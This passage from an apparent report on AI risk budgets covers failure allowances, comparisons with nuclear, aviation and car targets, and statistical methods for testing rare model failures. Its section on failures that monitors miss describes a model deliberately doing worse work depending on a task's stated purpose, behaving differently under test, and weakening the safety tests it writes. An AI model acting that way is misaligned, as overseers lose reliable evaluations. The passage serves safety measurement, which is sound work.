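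**A lifetime allowance** fixes the total harm for all time, not per year, and spends it on a schedule. The yearly shares have to shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds one. A standard choice is

share of year t = 6 ÷ (π² × t²),

which works because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6. Year 1 gets 61% of the allowance, year 2 gets 15%, year 5 gets 2.4% and year 10 gets 0.6%. After ten years 6% is left for the rest of time. The last column of the table applies this to a lifetime allowance of 10^-3 events, equal to ten years at the original rate of spending. Between year 1 and year 10 the share falls 100-fold and use grows 512-fold, so the budget per query falls about 51,000-fold.

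This schedule keeps the chance of the event below one in 1,000 however long people go on using AI. A constant yearly allowance, however small, would eventually use up any finite total. But the schedule is arbitrary. If the regulator applied the same formula to months instead of years, the first year would use up 95% of the allowance instead of 61%. Any schedule of this kind also allows the most risk at the beginning, when developers understand their models least. One could argue that early models need a larger allowance because they are the hardest to make safe, but this leaves later generations with almost no room for error.

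### Growing fleets of reactors and aircraft

Nuclear regulators mostly set safety targets for each reactor rather than for the whole fleet. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) surveys the targets in more than 20 countries and economies. The most common measure is core damage frequency, the yearly probability that a reactor's core suffers serious damage. In six countries, including China, Hungary and South Korea, the target is 10^-4 per reactor-year for existing plants and 10^-5 for new ones.

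The stricter figure for new plants happens to leave room for the fleet to grow. A fleet of 400 reactors at 10^-4 would average one damaged core every 25 years, and so would a fleet of 4,000 at 10^-5. But Gordon and colleagues attribute the difference to "modern safety expectations" and do not mention the number of plants. Safety improvements cost much less in a new design than in an existing plant.

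Some nuclear goals ignore the size of the fleet by design. Under the American goal, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death, which comes to 5 × 10^-7 a year for someone living within a mile. Another plant 500 miles away doesn't affect those neighbours, so the country could build any number of plants and still meet the goal. Britain's target for accidents that kill 100 people applies to a whole site, so two reactors on one site have to share it. Interest in the total risk from a site has grown since 2011, when three reactors melted down in the same accident at Fukushima in Japan, but limiting each site's total doesn't limit the number of sites.

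In nuclear power, errors in the estimated accident rate seem to have mattered more than growth in the number of reactors. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five damaged cores in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 3,000. A rate of 10^-5 per reactor-year would predict 0.15, and a rate of 10^-4 would predict 1.5. Three of the five were at Fukushima and had one cause, so the number of independent accidents is nearer three, which is not far from the 1.5 implied by the older target. The paper also estimates, from near misses, that the American rate fell about 100-fold after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and credits retrofits and learning. Operators made these improvements in response to the accident, not because a formula tied the target to the size of the fleet.

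Aviation design rules show the same pattern, as the FAA left its limit per flight hour unchanged in 2024. Growth did influence an industry-wide target. In 1997 a White House commission on aviation safety called for a fivefold cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years, warning that crashes would become more frequent if traffic grew and the rate did not change. The goal covered pilots, weather and maintenance, and no manufacturer had to divide it into new limits for each failure condition. With traffic growing by 4% a year, a fivefold cut over ten years would have reduced the yearly number of crashes by about 70%.

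The Dutch formula for hazardous sites is an exception on paper because its limit depends on the number of plants, but the limit used in practice is a fixed number.

### Why AI use is hard to bound

A nuclear regulator knows how many reactors exist because each needs a site and a licence. No one has an equivalent list of AI models in use. Nobody counts the queries that copies of open-weight models answer either, so the total needed to divide an acceptable level of risk into a per-query budget for them is unknown.

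Use of models inside other companies' products is easier to count but harder to interpret. Google can meter every token that passes through its APIs, but it may not know whether a given token went to a game, a bank or a clinic, and the harm conversion factor differs enormously between them. The business that built the product knows what it is used for, but sees only its own share of the traffic.

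Agents let use grow faster than the number of users. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Agents can also start other agents. If one agent starts three helpers and each helper starts three more, a single instruction puts 13 agents to work, and a limit on the number of users or instructions would not count the 12 helpers. Five times as many users, each running twice as many agents for twice as long, would produce 20 times as many agent-hours. A regulator who wanted to cap agents would have to measure the work itself, perhaps by the computing power it uses.

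Frequent new versions cause a different problem. Google released two Gemini 4 models in October 2026 alone. If each version had its own lifetime allowance, a developer could restart the schedule at year 1 several times a year, and ten versions would have ten allowances. To prevent this, the allowance would have to belong to the developer or the service, with each new version inheriting only what its predecessors had not used.

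New versions also reach their full exposure quickly. In the 48 hours after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, traffic rose to about twice its previous peak, according to 董, and within days OpenAI's agents had eight million weekly users. That figure includes a newly launched product, so part of the increase may come from a change in what OpenAI counted. By contrast, the 737 MAX fleet took 22 months to reach 387 aircraft.

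When a shared risk total is divided among AI systems by their share of use, the division can quickly go out of date. Rijo cites a survey by the measurement firm Comscore in which ChatGPT's share of American prompts to seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore gave no margins of error. If a regulator had divided a fixed total by January's shares, and the number of prompts had stayed the same, by June Gemini's failure rate would have had to fall by 43% and ChatGPT's could have risen by 40%, solely because their shares had changed.

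Dividing by current use avoids this but creates a commons problem. If a developer with half the market doubles its traffic, total use rises by half, so everyone's budget per query falls by a third, including that of rivals that haven't grown. That developer bears only part of the burden of the stricter budget, so each developer has a reason to grow before the others do.

With tradable allowances, like the permits some governments issue for pollution, a growing company would have to buy part of another company's allowance or improve its own model, whichever was cheaper, and the total allowed risk would stay the same. This would work only if the regulator could measure each company's failures, since a company that understated its failure rate could sell allowances it was still using. Trading would also let risk shift to the most profitable uses, and the people harmed by those uses might have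 gained nothing from the trade.

### Benefits that grow with use

The argument for a constant failure rate is that benefits also grow with use. Two trillion queries should do about twice as much good and twice as much harm as one trillion similar queries, so a society that accepted the first trade-off has no obvious reason to reject the second. A fixed yearly limit on total harm would hold a popular product to a stricter per-use standard than an unpopular one. It could also push people towards something worse, such as no medical advice at all. TU Delft makes the general point that rules can be too strict as well as too lenient.

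This argument defeats the fixed total for many harms, but it does not quite establish a constant rate. Much of the cost of making a model safer is a one-off cost of research and training, which does not depend on how many people use the result. As use grows, the same spending protects more people, so the worthwhile level of safety rises. Let it cost K ÷ p a year to hold the failure rate at p, and let each failure do damage worth D on average. The rate that minimises the sum of the two costs is

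p = √(K ÷ (N × D)).

If use grows 100-fold, the best failure rate per use falls 10-fold and expected harm rises 10-fold, a result between keeping the rate fixed and keeping total expected harm fixed. The rate falls with the square root of use because of the assumed cost curve. With a different curve, it should still fall as use grows, provided that safety work benefits every user at once.

A constant failure rate per query can also let the risk to each person rise. Someone who sends 50% more messages, as OpenAI's new users did within six months, takes on 50% more risk. The extra messages may be worth that risk to the sender, but a fraud victim's risk grows with other people's use, and those people get the benefit. For harms like fraud, limiting the risk to each potential victim would be fairer than keeping the rate per query constant.

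The argument fails when harm grows faster than use, or when no later benefit could make up for the harm. A hospital system that copes with a hundred poisonings a year may not cope with ten thousand. The risk of an irreversible catastrophe accumulates from year to year, so more use means a greater chance that the benefits stop altogether. A lifetime allowance suits this kind of harm better than a yearly one, even though it soon requires failure rates that no developer could achieve by improving the model alone. The developer could then comply only by limiting use or making each failure less dangerous.

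## Testing whether a model meets its budget

Whichever policy a regulator adopts for growing use, someone has to measure how often the model fails. Testers can measure the rate of common failures by counting them. But a million test queries would be far too few to check the worked example's budget of 10^-10 failures per query, because a model that failed 1,000 times more often than that would still have a 90% chance of getting through them without failing.

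### The rule of three

A test without failures still limits how high the failure rate can be. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each query, independently of the others, and a tester sends n queries drawn at random from real use. The chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). The tester works out the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

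A model with a failure rate of 3 ÷ n has about a 5% chance of completing n independent trials without a failure, and a model with a higher rate has an even smaller chance. If a model completes n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that a model meets a budget of 10^-10 failures per use takes 3 × 10^10 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

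| Failure budget per query | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them at a trillion queries a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 3 × 10^6 | 95 seconds |
| 10^-8 | 3 × 10^8 | 2.6 hours |
| 10^-10 (the worked example) | 3 × 10^10 | 11 days |
| 10^-13 (the same, if one failure in 1,000 leads to the event) | 3 × 10^13 | 30 years |
| 10^-20 (Russell's extinction rate, divided by queries) | 3 × 10^20 | 300 million years |

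The test often fails models that meet their budget. A model that fails at exactly the permitted rate has a 5% chance of passing, and one that fails half as often has a 22% chance. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a failure rate about one-sixtieth of its budget. A test nearly six times as long could allow ten failures at the same confidence, and a model with half the permitted failure rate would then pass about three times in four.

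A large company could generate thirty billion answers. At 500 tokens each, they would total 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, the number Google's products processed every three and a half hours in May 2026. Grading the answers is harder. At one minute each, people would need about 250,000 working years, so an AI judge would have to do most of the grading. If the judge missed half of all failures, a test of n answers that found none would show only that the failure rate was below 6 ÷ n. If it wrongly flagged one good answer in a million, people would have to recheck 30,000 answers.

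The rule also assumes that the test queries are a fair sample of what users will send, so it doesn't cover users who search for failures. For agents, showing that a model meets the budget of 10^-7 failures per hour takes 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 agents working continuously for a year on tasks typical of real use.

### The classic case against testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, so its average time to failure is about 10^10 hours. Testing one such machine until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing ten at once would take 10^9 hours, or about 114,000 years, and they thought budgets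 would rarely allow more than ten. At the airliner limit of 10^-9 failures per hour, a single machine would also take about 114,000 years on average to fail once. The rule of three requires three times as long with no failures.

Extrapolating from debugging did not save enough time to make testing practical when Butler and Finelli tried it. The failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, and a curve fitted to the decline might predict the rate after further fixes. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. They needed a rate of about 3 × 10^-15 per input. On the fitted curve, that meant removing 23 bugs, and the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years to appear. For the experiment's other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

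Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why testing brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining bugs cause failures less often, so each further improvement takes more testing. In their data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cited evidence that about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

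Fixing a fault can introduce a new one, and nothing limits how bad the new one might be, so only another long run without failures would restore confidence. Retraining an AI model changes far more than a bug fix does, so failure-free trials of the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method existed for validating very low failure rates in systems that rely on complex software.

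Redundancy could also reduce the testing needed, but as with aircraft parts, the calculation requires independent failures. A developer could test a model and a separate safety filter to a failure rate of 10^-5 each, which takes only 300,000 trials apiece without a failure, and multiply the two rates to get 10^-10. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot establish independence at such low rates, and that tests of separately written programs gave reason to doubt it. If one in 1,000 model failures involved an input that also defeated the filter, the combined rate would be about 10^-8, a hundred times the budget.

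These arguments apply less directly to chatbots. Butler and Finelli conceded that testers could measure very low failure rates in a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. A flight computer gets about ten inputs a second and few copies exist, whereas a company can answer millions of chatbot queries at once because they don't have to arrive one after another.

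Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they said that other doubts then matter more, such as whether testers can trust the test equipment and the judge of correct answers. They also denied having set any fixed limit, such as the 10^-4 that others often credited to them, and said the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

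More trials can't remove doubt about whether a test is sound. Suppose a regulator is 99% sure that a test was sound and the failure rate is 10^-10, but sees a 1% chance that the test was flawed and the true rate is 10^-6. The expected rate is then about 10^-8, almost all of it from the chance of a flaw. Such flaws are plausible. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025), a talk on analyses that claim accidents are as improbable as regulators require, Strigini said that the claims "are so often wrong".

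### Forecasting the riskiest queries

If testers can't run enough trials, they can try to learn more from each one. Besides checking whether a single answer is a failure, they can estimate the probability that the query produces a failure, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sending the query many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to a harmful answer. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 shows that the model is closer to failing than one with a probability of one in a billion, even if neither produces a failure in the test.

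They extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of S is close to a straight line at high scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The score that one query in n exceeds is the one for which S = 1 ÷ n, which gives

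ψ(n) ≈ −(ln n + b) ÷ a.

Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger n. The published version has the sign of b reversed.

Suppose the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a score of −2.6, which means a failure probability of about one in 700,000, and the fitted score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries. At a million queries, the riskiest query has a score of −1.1 and fails 5% of the time. At a billion, it has a score of 0.4 and fails about half the time. If one query in a billion fails at least half the time, those queries alone make the average failure rate at least 5 × 10^-10, five times the budget, even though no test query had a failure probability above about one in 700,000.

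Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most experiments, they measured the probability that a query would produce one specific harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual highest probability.

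The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. They fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that assumed the scores follow a bell curve was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude and too low 72% of the time. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given failure probability were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

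They also ran smaller tests closer to real use. When they sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for key terms anywhere in the text, the average error in forecasting the worst query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. The error was 0.06 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between harmless and power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under many different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). The behaviors in these tests were much more probable than a specific sentence, which leaves less room for large errors.

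The largest deployment that Jones and colleagues simulated was under 1,000 times the size of the test for the worst query, and 5,000 times for the combined risk. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a trillion would require a factor of a billion. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but they could not check this, and an error in the slope matters more with every factor of ten. They also assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same mix and that attackers don't adapt.

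*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains where the forecast errors come from. Random variation among the top scores tends to push the forecast slightly too high when the line is fitted to ten of them. Curvature in the tail can push it either way. The dangerous error occurs when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that appears in use. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs, so the forecast is too low.

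They found the dangerous kind of error in practice. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low even though they extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050, a factor of about eight. A developer can't tell from the test set alone which error dominates, so a forecast of low risk is weak evidence that a model meets its budget, while a forecast of high risk is a better reason to act.

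Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make it easier to forecast. During training they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, forecast the deployment part's highest scores from the test part, and adjust the model to reduce the error. They tested this on a game in which users try to extract a secret password from the model. The squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude.

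Without a safeguard, the training cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest leak probability from 0.11 to over 0.5, because a model can also become more predictable by failing more often. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any adjustment that works by raising a score. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They trained no model with more than eight billion parameters, and they warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of risk.

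### Sampling from a less safe model

Forecasts of this kind depend on good estimates for individual queries, and ordinary sampling is slow at finding rare answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 openly harmful requests, without trying to trick them. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most likely reply. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

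To estimate these rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers, draw replies from that version, and correct for the change. Each harmful reply x counts with the weight

w(x) = P_original(x) ÷ P_unsafe(x),

the probability of that reply from the original model divided by its probability from the unsafe one. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights divided by the number of replies. If the unsafe model produced 100 harmful replies in 1,000, and each was 10,000 times less likely from the original, the estimate would be 100 × 10^-4 ÷ 1,000 = 10^-5. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 replies to see one such failure.

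The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies and could estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 from 500 replies. It works poorly if the unsafe model rarely gives the kinds of harmful reply the original model would give, because a few replies then get very large weights. It also needs access to the model's parameters and a judge that recognises harm.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10^-12 to 1.5 × 10^-3. The lower figure is too small to confirm by direct counting, but a result for one wording clearly doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

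Pernice and Aranguri sample from blends of a model and a less safe version of it. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, plot the logarithm of that rate against the blend's proportions, and extend the line to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to distinguish requests the model answers at least once in 100,000 tries from those it never answers. They observed the linear trend empirically and say it may not hold elsewhere.

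In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a technique from physics to estimate how often a model produces rare outputs. Their program repeatedly cuts a completion at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours unusual text. They then correct the estimates for that bias. They gave a tiny model trained on children's stories one opening about a rhinoceros and estimated how often it would write something very hard to read. According to the paper's lay summary, eight million generations were enough to study completions with an estimated frequency of one in a hundred trillion.

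Many of those completions were gibberish. The readability formula gives higher scores to longer words and sentences, so "Trurururu" repeated for most of a line scored as university-level text. A rare-event method finds outputs that score highly on the automatic measure, so a flawed measure of harm would produce a precise estimate of the wrong thing. Dorman and colleagues also found that some tail estimates could change substantially with longer runs, though probably not by an order of magnitude.

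In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of the model to make a chosen event more common, while limiting how far the copy drifts from the original, and then apply the same kind of weights as Angell and colleagues. They went further in checking their estimates, testing the method on more than 300 artificial events whose true probabilities, down to 10^-9, they could establish separately. For the simplest type of event, at probabilities from 10^-7 to 10^-9, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the cost of retraining. On the 120-million-parameter GPT-2 Small, for events rarer than 10^-7, estimates from 128 samples fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth 95% of the time. They also tried the physics method on events with verified probabilities below about 10^-5, and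 it never found one.

### From one prompt to all traffic

None of these methods estimates a failure rate over everything that users send.

| Work | What it estimates | How far direct counting has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The riskiest queries in a larger set of the same kind | From 1,000 queries or fewer to 500,000 |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | The same, after training the model to be predictable | From 250 real prompts to 2,050 |
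| Angell and colleagues | Harm from one prompt, then the worst case among unseen rewordings | Probabilities of about 10^-4 |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Compliance with one harmful prompt | About 10^-5 |
| Dorman and colleagues | Unusual text after one prompt | About 10^-6 |
| Yang and colleagues | Artificial events after one prompt | 10^-9 |

Combining random sampling with importance sampling gives no stronger guarantee than ordinary testing. A developer could draw 10,000 prompts at random from real traffic, use importance sampling to estimate the failure probability of each, and average the results. But even if every estimate were perfect, the sample may have missed the dangerous prompts. By the rule of three, up to three in 10,000 prompts in real traffic could be of a kind that always fails without any appearing in the sample. The guaranteed limit is therefore 3 × 10^-4, the same as 10,000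 ordinary test queries would give.

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers a developer has to sample, but not the number of prompts. To get from 3 × 10^-4 to 10^-10, the developer must either test 30 billion prompts or make an assumption about the untested ones, as Jones and colleagues do when they extrapolate along a straight line.

### A certificate against a published limit

Levy and Perl want a regulator to be able to check a model without seeing inside it. In their scheme, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs it applies to, ε. The developer must then show, at a stated confidence level, that the model's failure rate on those inputs is no higher than δ. Anyone can repeat the test, and the developer must do so after each significant update.

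For the measurement, Levy and Perl use a tool called RoMA, for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. It takes one input that a neural network classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. If those confidences follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability that an altered copy pushes a wrong answer above a threshold t is

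1 − Φ((t − μ) ÷ σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With a mean of 0.14, a standard deviation of 0.06 and a threshold of 0.5, the threshold lies six standard deviations above the mean, and the probability is about 10^-9. A modest number of copies can give the mean and standard deviation, so the tool seems to reach one in a billion cheaply.

RoMA needs fewer samples only because it assumes a normal distribution. A distribution with the same mean and standard deviation but heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom) puts the failure probability near 3 × 10^-4, almost 300,000 times higher. RoMA does check for normality with the Anderson-Darling test, and tries to transform the data if they fail. The check would probably catch a difference that large, but it covers only the sampled values, and much subtler departures from normality also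 change a one-in-a-billion tail probability.

The check often failed for language models when testers changed single characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, because the confidences did not fit a bell curve even after the transformation. Levy and Perl accept that the method then offers no formal guarantee, but point out that its estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of exact counts. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where exact calculation is possible, the error was under 1%. These errors are small when measuring robustness of around 94%, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than a limit of 10^-9.

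If the data are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl would narrow the range of inputs until they are, for instance by swapping words for synonyms instead of altering characters, and flag the rest as uncertified. The certificate would then cover only inputs that fit the statistical assumption and, in this example, would exclude the typing errors that users still make. Their other fallback is to count every possible input, which is impractical for a large model.

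An extended version, gRoMA, applies RoMA to many randomly drawn inputs of one category, averages the results, and adds a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality. This is a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. To keep the margin within m at a confidence of 1 − α, it requires

n = ln(1 ÷ α) ÷ (2m²) inputs.

Levy and Perl say that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample needed for δ = 10^-9 at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. It is about 2 × 10^18 queries, or two million years at a trillion queries a year. They acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. Under the rule of three, adjusted to 99% confidence, a test with no failures would need 4.6 × 10^9 queries.

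Their case study is an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. They set δ at 10^-9 per hour and divide it among camera glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The case study explains the procedure but gives no measured failure rate. It also doesn't convert RoMA's estimate, which is a probability per altered image, into a probability per hour, the unit of δ. Pai had to make a similar conversion using the number of images per sign and the number of misses that would silence the alert. Because gRoMA starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, it leaves out the pedestrians that the network misses in unaltered images.

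Extending RoMA to a chatbot is a larger step still, because a braking system has to decide whether a pedestrian is there, while a chatbot can fail in any way that people might define as failure. RoMA's designers also modelled it on aviation, so it measures only random disturbances and not deliberate attacks. This omission matters more for a chatbot than for a braking system, which few people would sabotage, because a chatbot's attackers are the people most likely to turn a failure into a disaster.

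The scheme's sequence of steps is more useful than RoMA, the tool it uses. A regulator could keep the public limit, the stated range of inputs and the repeat test after each update, and replace RoMA with plain random sampling, using the rule of three to bound the failure rate. The bounds would be looser, but they would not depend on assuming a normal distribution.

### Deployment as a test

A service that handles a trillion queries a year collects 3 × 10^10 of them in 11 days. These queries come from real use, so the developer doesn't have to choose a representative sample, at least until the mix of queries changes. If the model failed at the permitted rate of 10^-10, the developer would see about 100 failures in a year, enough to put the true rate between roughly 0.8 and 1.2 times the budget.

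A model with no failures so far may still fail soon. Derek Jones's *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), a message to an engineering mailing list, quotes a rule of thumb from Littlewood that after n hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next n hours is about 50%. The same reasoning applies to queries. A model that has run for 11 days without a failure has about an even chance of failing in the next 11, even though its record shows with 95% confidence that it meets its budget.

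Learning from use makes sense only if a failure is survivable. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could start their working lives under a less strict requirement, as an open political decision about acceptable risk. The budget formula shows when a cautious start can lead to full use. After n clean queries the failure rate is below 3 ÷ n, so the cap on use, T ÷ (p × c), becomes

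N = T × n ÷ (3c).

In the worked example, T is 10^-4 events a year for one failure condition and c is one in a million, so a clean run justifies a release with about 33 times as many queries. Three million clean queries in the laboratory would allow a release of 100 million. If each stage stayed clean, the next three could have 3.3 billion, 110 billion and more than a trillion queries. Each stage could use up a whole year's allowance, so the regulator would have to count all the stages against the total.

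If one failure in 1,000 led to the event, a clean run would justify only a thirtieth as much use as it contained, so the release could never grow. The threshold is c = T ÷ 3, or about one in 30,000 here. Above it, failures are too dangerous to learn from in use, and evidence has to come from elsewhere.

The developer must also be able to correct a failure in time. A model that fails once in a million queries would fail 2,700 times a day at full traffic, but 27 times a day if the developer had released it to 1% of users. A small release therefore limits the damage while engineers work on a fix, though it can't undo a failure that has already given someone a weapon recipe.

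Jones and colleagues also suggest watching for near misses. A company could track the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and forecast how much longer the service can run before a failure becomes likely. The forecast would give some warning and would draw on real queries instead of invented ones, but it would miss a new kind of input until somebody sent it.

### Failures that monitors miss

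This test depends on detecting failures. If monitors catch a share s of them, n uses without an alarm show only that the failure rate is below 3 ÷ (n × s). At s = 1%, the 11 days become three years. A developer can estimate s by planting failures in the traffic and counting how many the monitors flag, but planted failures resemble the ones developers already know about, so the estimate may not hold for unfamiliar ones.

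Some failures would look like ordinary mistakes. A model might do worse work on certain tasks, for example by dropping solutions that would have worked, without showing this in its reports. A monitor that read one transcript at a time would have little to flag, because models often fail at hard tasks anyway.

The developer could give the model matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, such as code for a safety test and code for a product, and compare the results. A gap between the two groups would show that the model's results depend on the stated purpose, even if no single transcript did.

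This comparison is practical only for common failures. If the model completed 50% of the tasks in one group and 40% in the other, the developer would need roughly 400 independent tasks in each group to detect the difference reliably. Distinguishing a failure rate of 2 × 10^-10 from one of 10^-10 with the same reliability would take more than 200 billion tasks in each group.

A model whose behaviour depended on a task's apparent purpose might also behave differently in a test than in use, so finding no failures in the laboratory would be weaker evidence about its failure rate in deployment. Angell and colleagues also warn that a capable enough misaligned system could produce harmful answers that judges fail to recognise. If a developer also used such a model to write its safety tests, the tests could be weaker without the developer knowing. They would then find fewer failures, and the model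 under test would appear to meet its budget.

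## Per-hour targets for self-driving cars, and what general-purpose AI has instead

Self-driving cars already have a published safety target per hour of use in the EU. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to apply for EU approval of vehicles that drive with nobody at the wheel. The rules, Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, suggest a limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours.

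### Where the EU's figure comes from

The regulation requires manufacturers to keep their vehicles free of unreasonable safety risks compared with similar transport services. They must define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account any available accident data, the performance of careful and competent drivers, and the state of the technology. A footnote gives 10^-7 as an "indicative" criterion, based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use another metric if they can show that it also leads to an absence of unreasonable risk.

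*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona et al., 2024), the European Commission's guidance for manufacturers and approval authorities, describes the footnote as only one example of a criterion. A manufacturer could instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use a qualitative criterion. The guidance attributes the figure to aggregated EU accident data but doesn't show the calculation. Presumably the Commission divided road deaths by the hours vehicles spent on the road. The deaths include everyone killed in a crash, not just people in the vehicle.

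If so, the figure has a tolerated total built into it, the number of people who already die on Europe's roads. In the United States, about 36,560 road deaths a year correspond to roughly 5 × 10^-7 per hour of driving, which implies 73 billion hours. At the EU's rate, the same amount of driving would cause about 7,300 deaths a year. An engineer can apply the limit to one car without asking whether that total would be acceptable, but somebody should ask before automated cars do most of the driving. In 2018, Junietz, Steininger and Winner compared the risks people accept in several fields and concluded that the acceptable accident rate depends on which group is at risk and on the share of vehicles that are automated.

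The car figure happens to equal the 10^-7 per flight hour that British officials allowed for all of an airliner's system failures together. The aviation figure counts accidents, while the car figure counts deaths, so a crash that killed 200 people would count once toward the aviation figure and 200 times toward the car figure.

Ciuffo and colleagues point out weaknesses in the baseline. The data average over very different vehicles and roads. The researchers therefore suggest comparing a robotaxi with taxis and a driverless truck with ordinary trucks. The data also don't separate competent drivers from the rest, and people involved in fatal crashes are especially unrepresentative of careful drivers. A manufacturer could allow for this by choosing a stricter limit. The guidance adds that the public may accept fewer crashes from automated vehicles than from ordinary ones.

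A per-hour target also allows more deaths per kilometre at lower speeds. The EU's figure allows five deaths per billion kilometres at 20 kilometres per hour, but only one at 100. A passenger who wants to get somewhere would probably care more about the risk per kilometre. France's transport ministry calculated per-kilometre accident rates for motorways and urban public transport separately in DGITM's *Accident data for safety validation* (2022), and warned that the results depend on the methods and data used.

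### Rules adopted in 2026

The EU amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change the footnote. The amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026), mainly concerns automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Previously, manufacturers could use the EU's special scheme for driverless vehicles only if they registered no more than 1,500 of each type a year. The amendment lifts that limit for valet parking and adds technical requirements for it.

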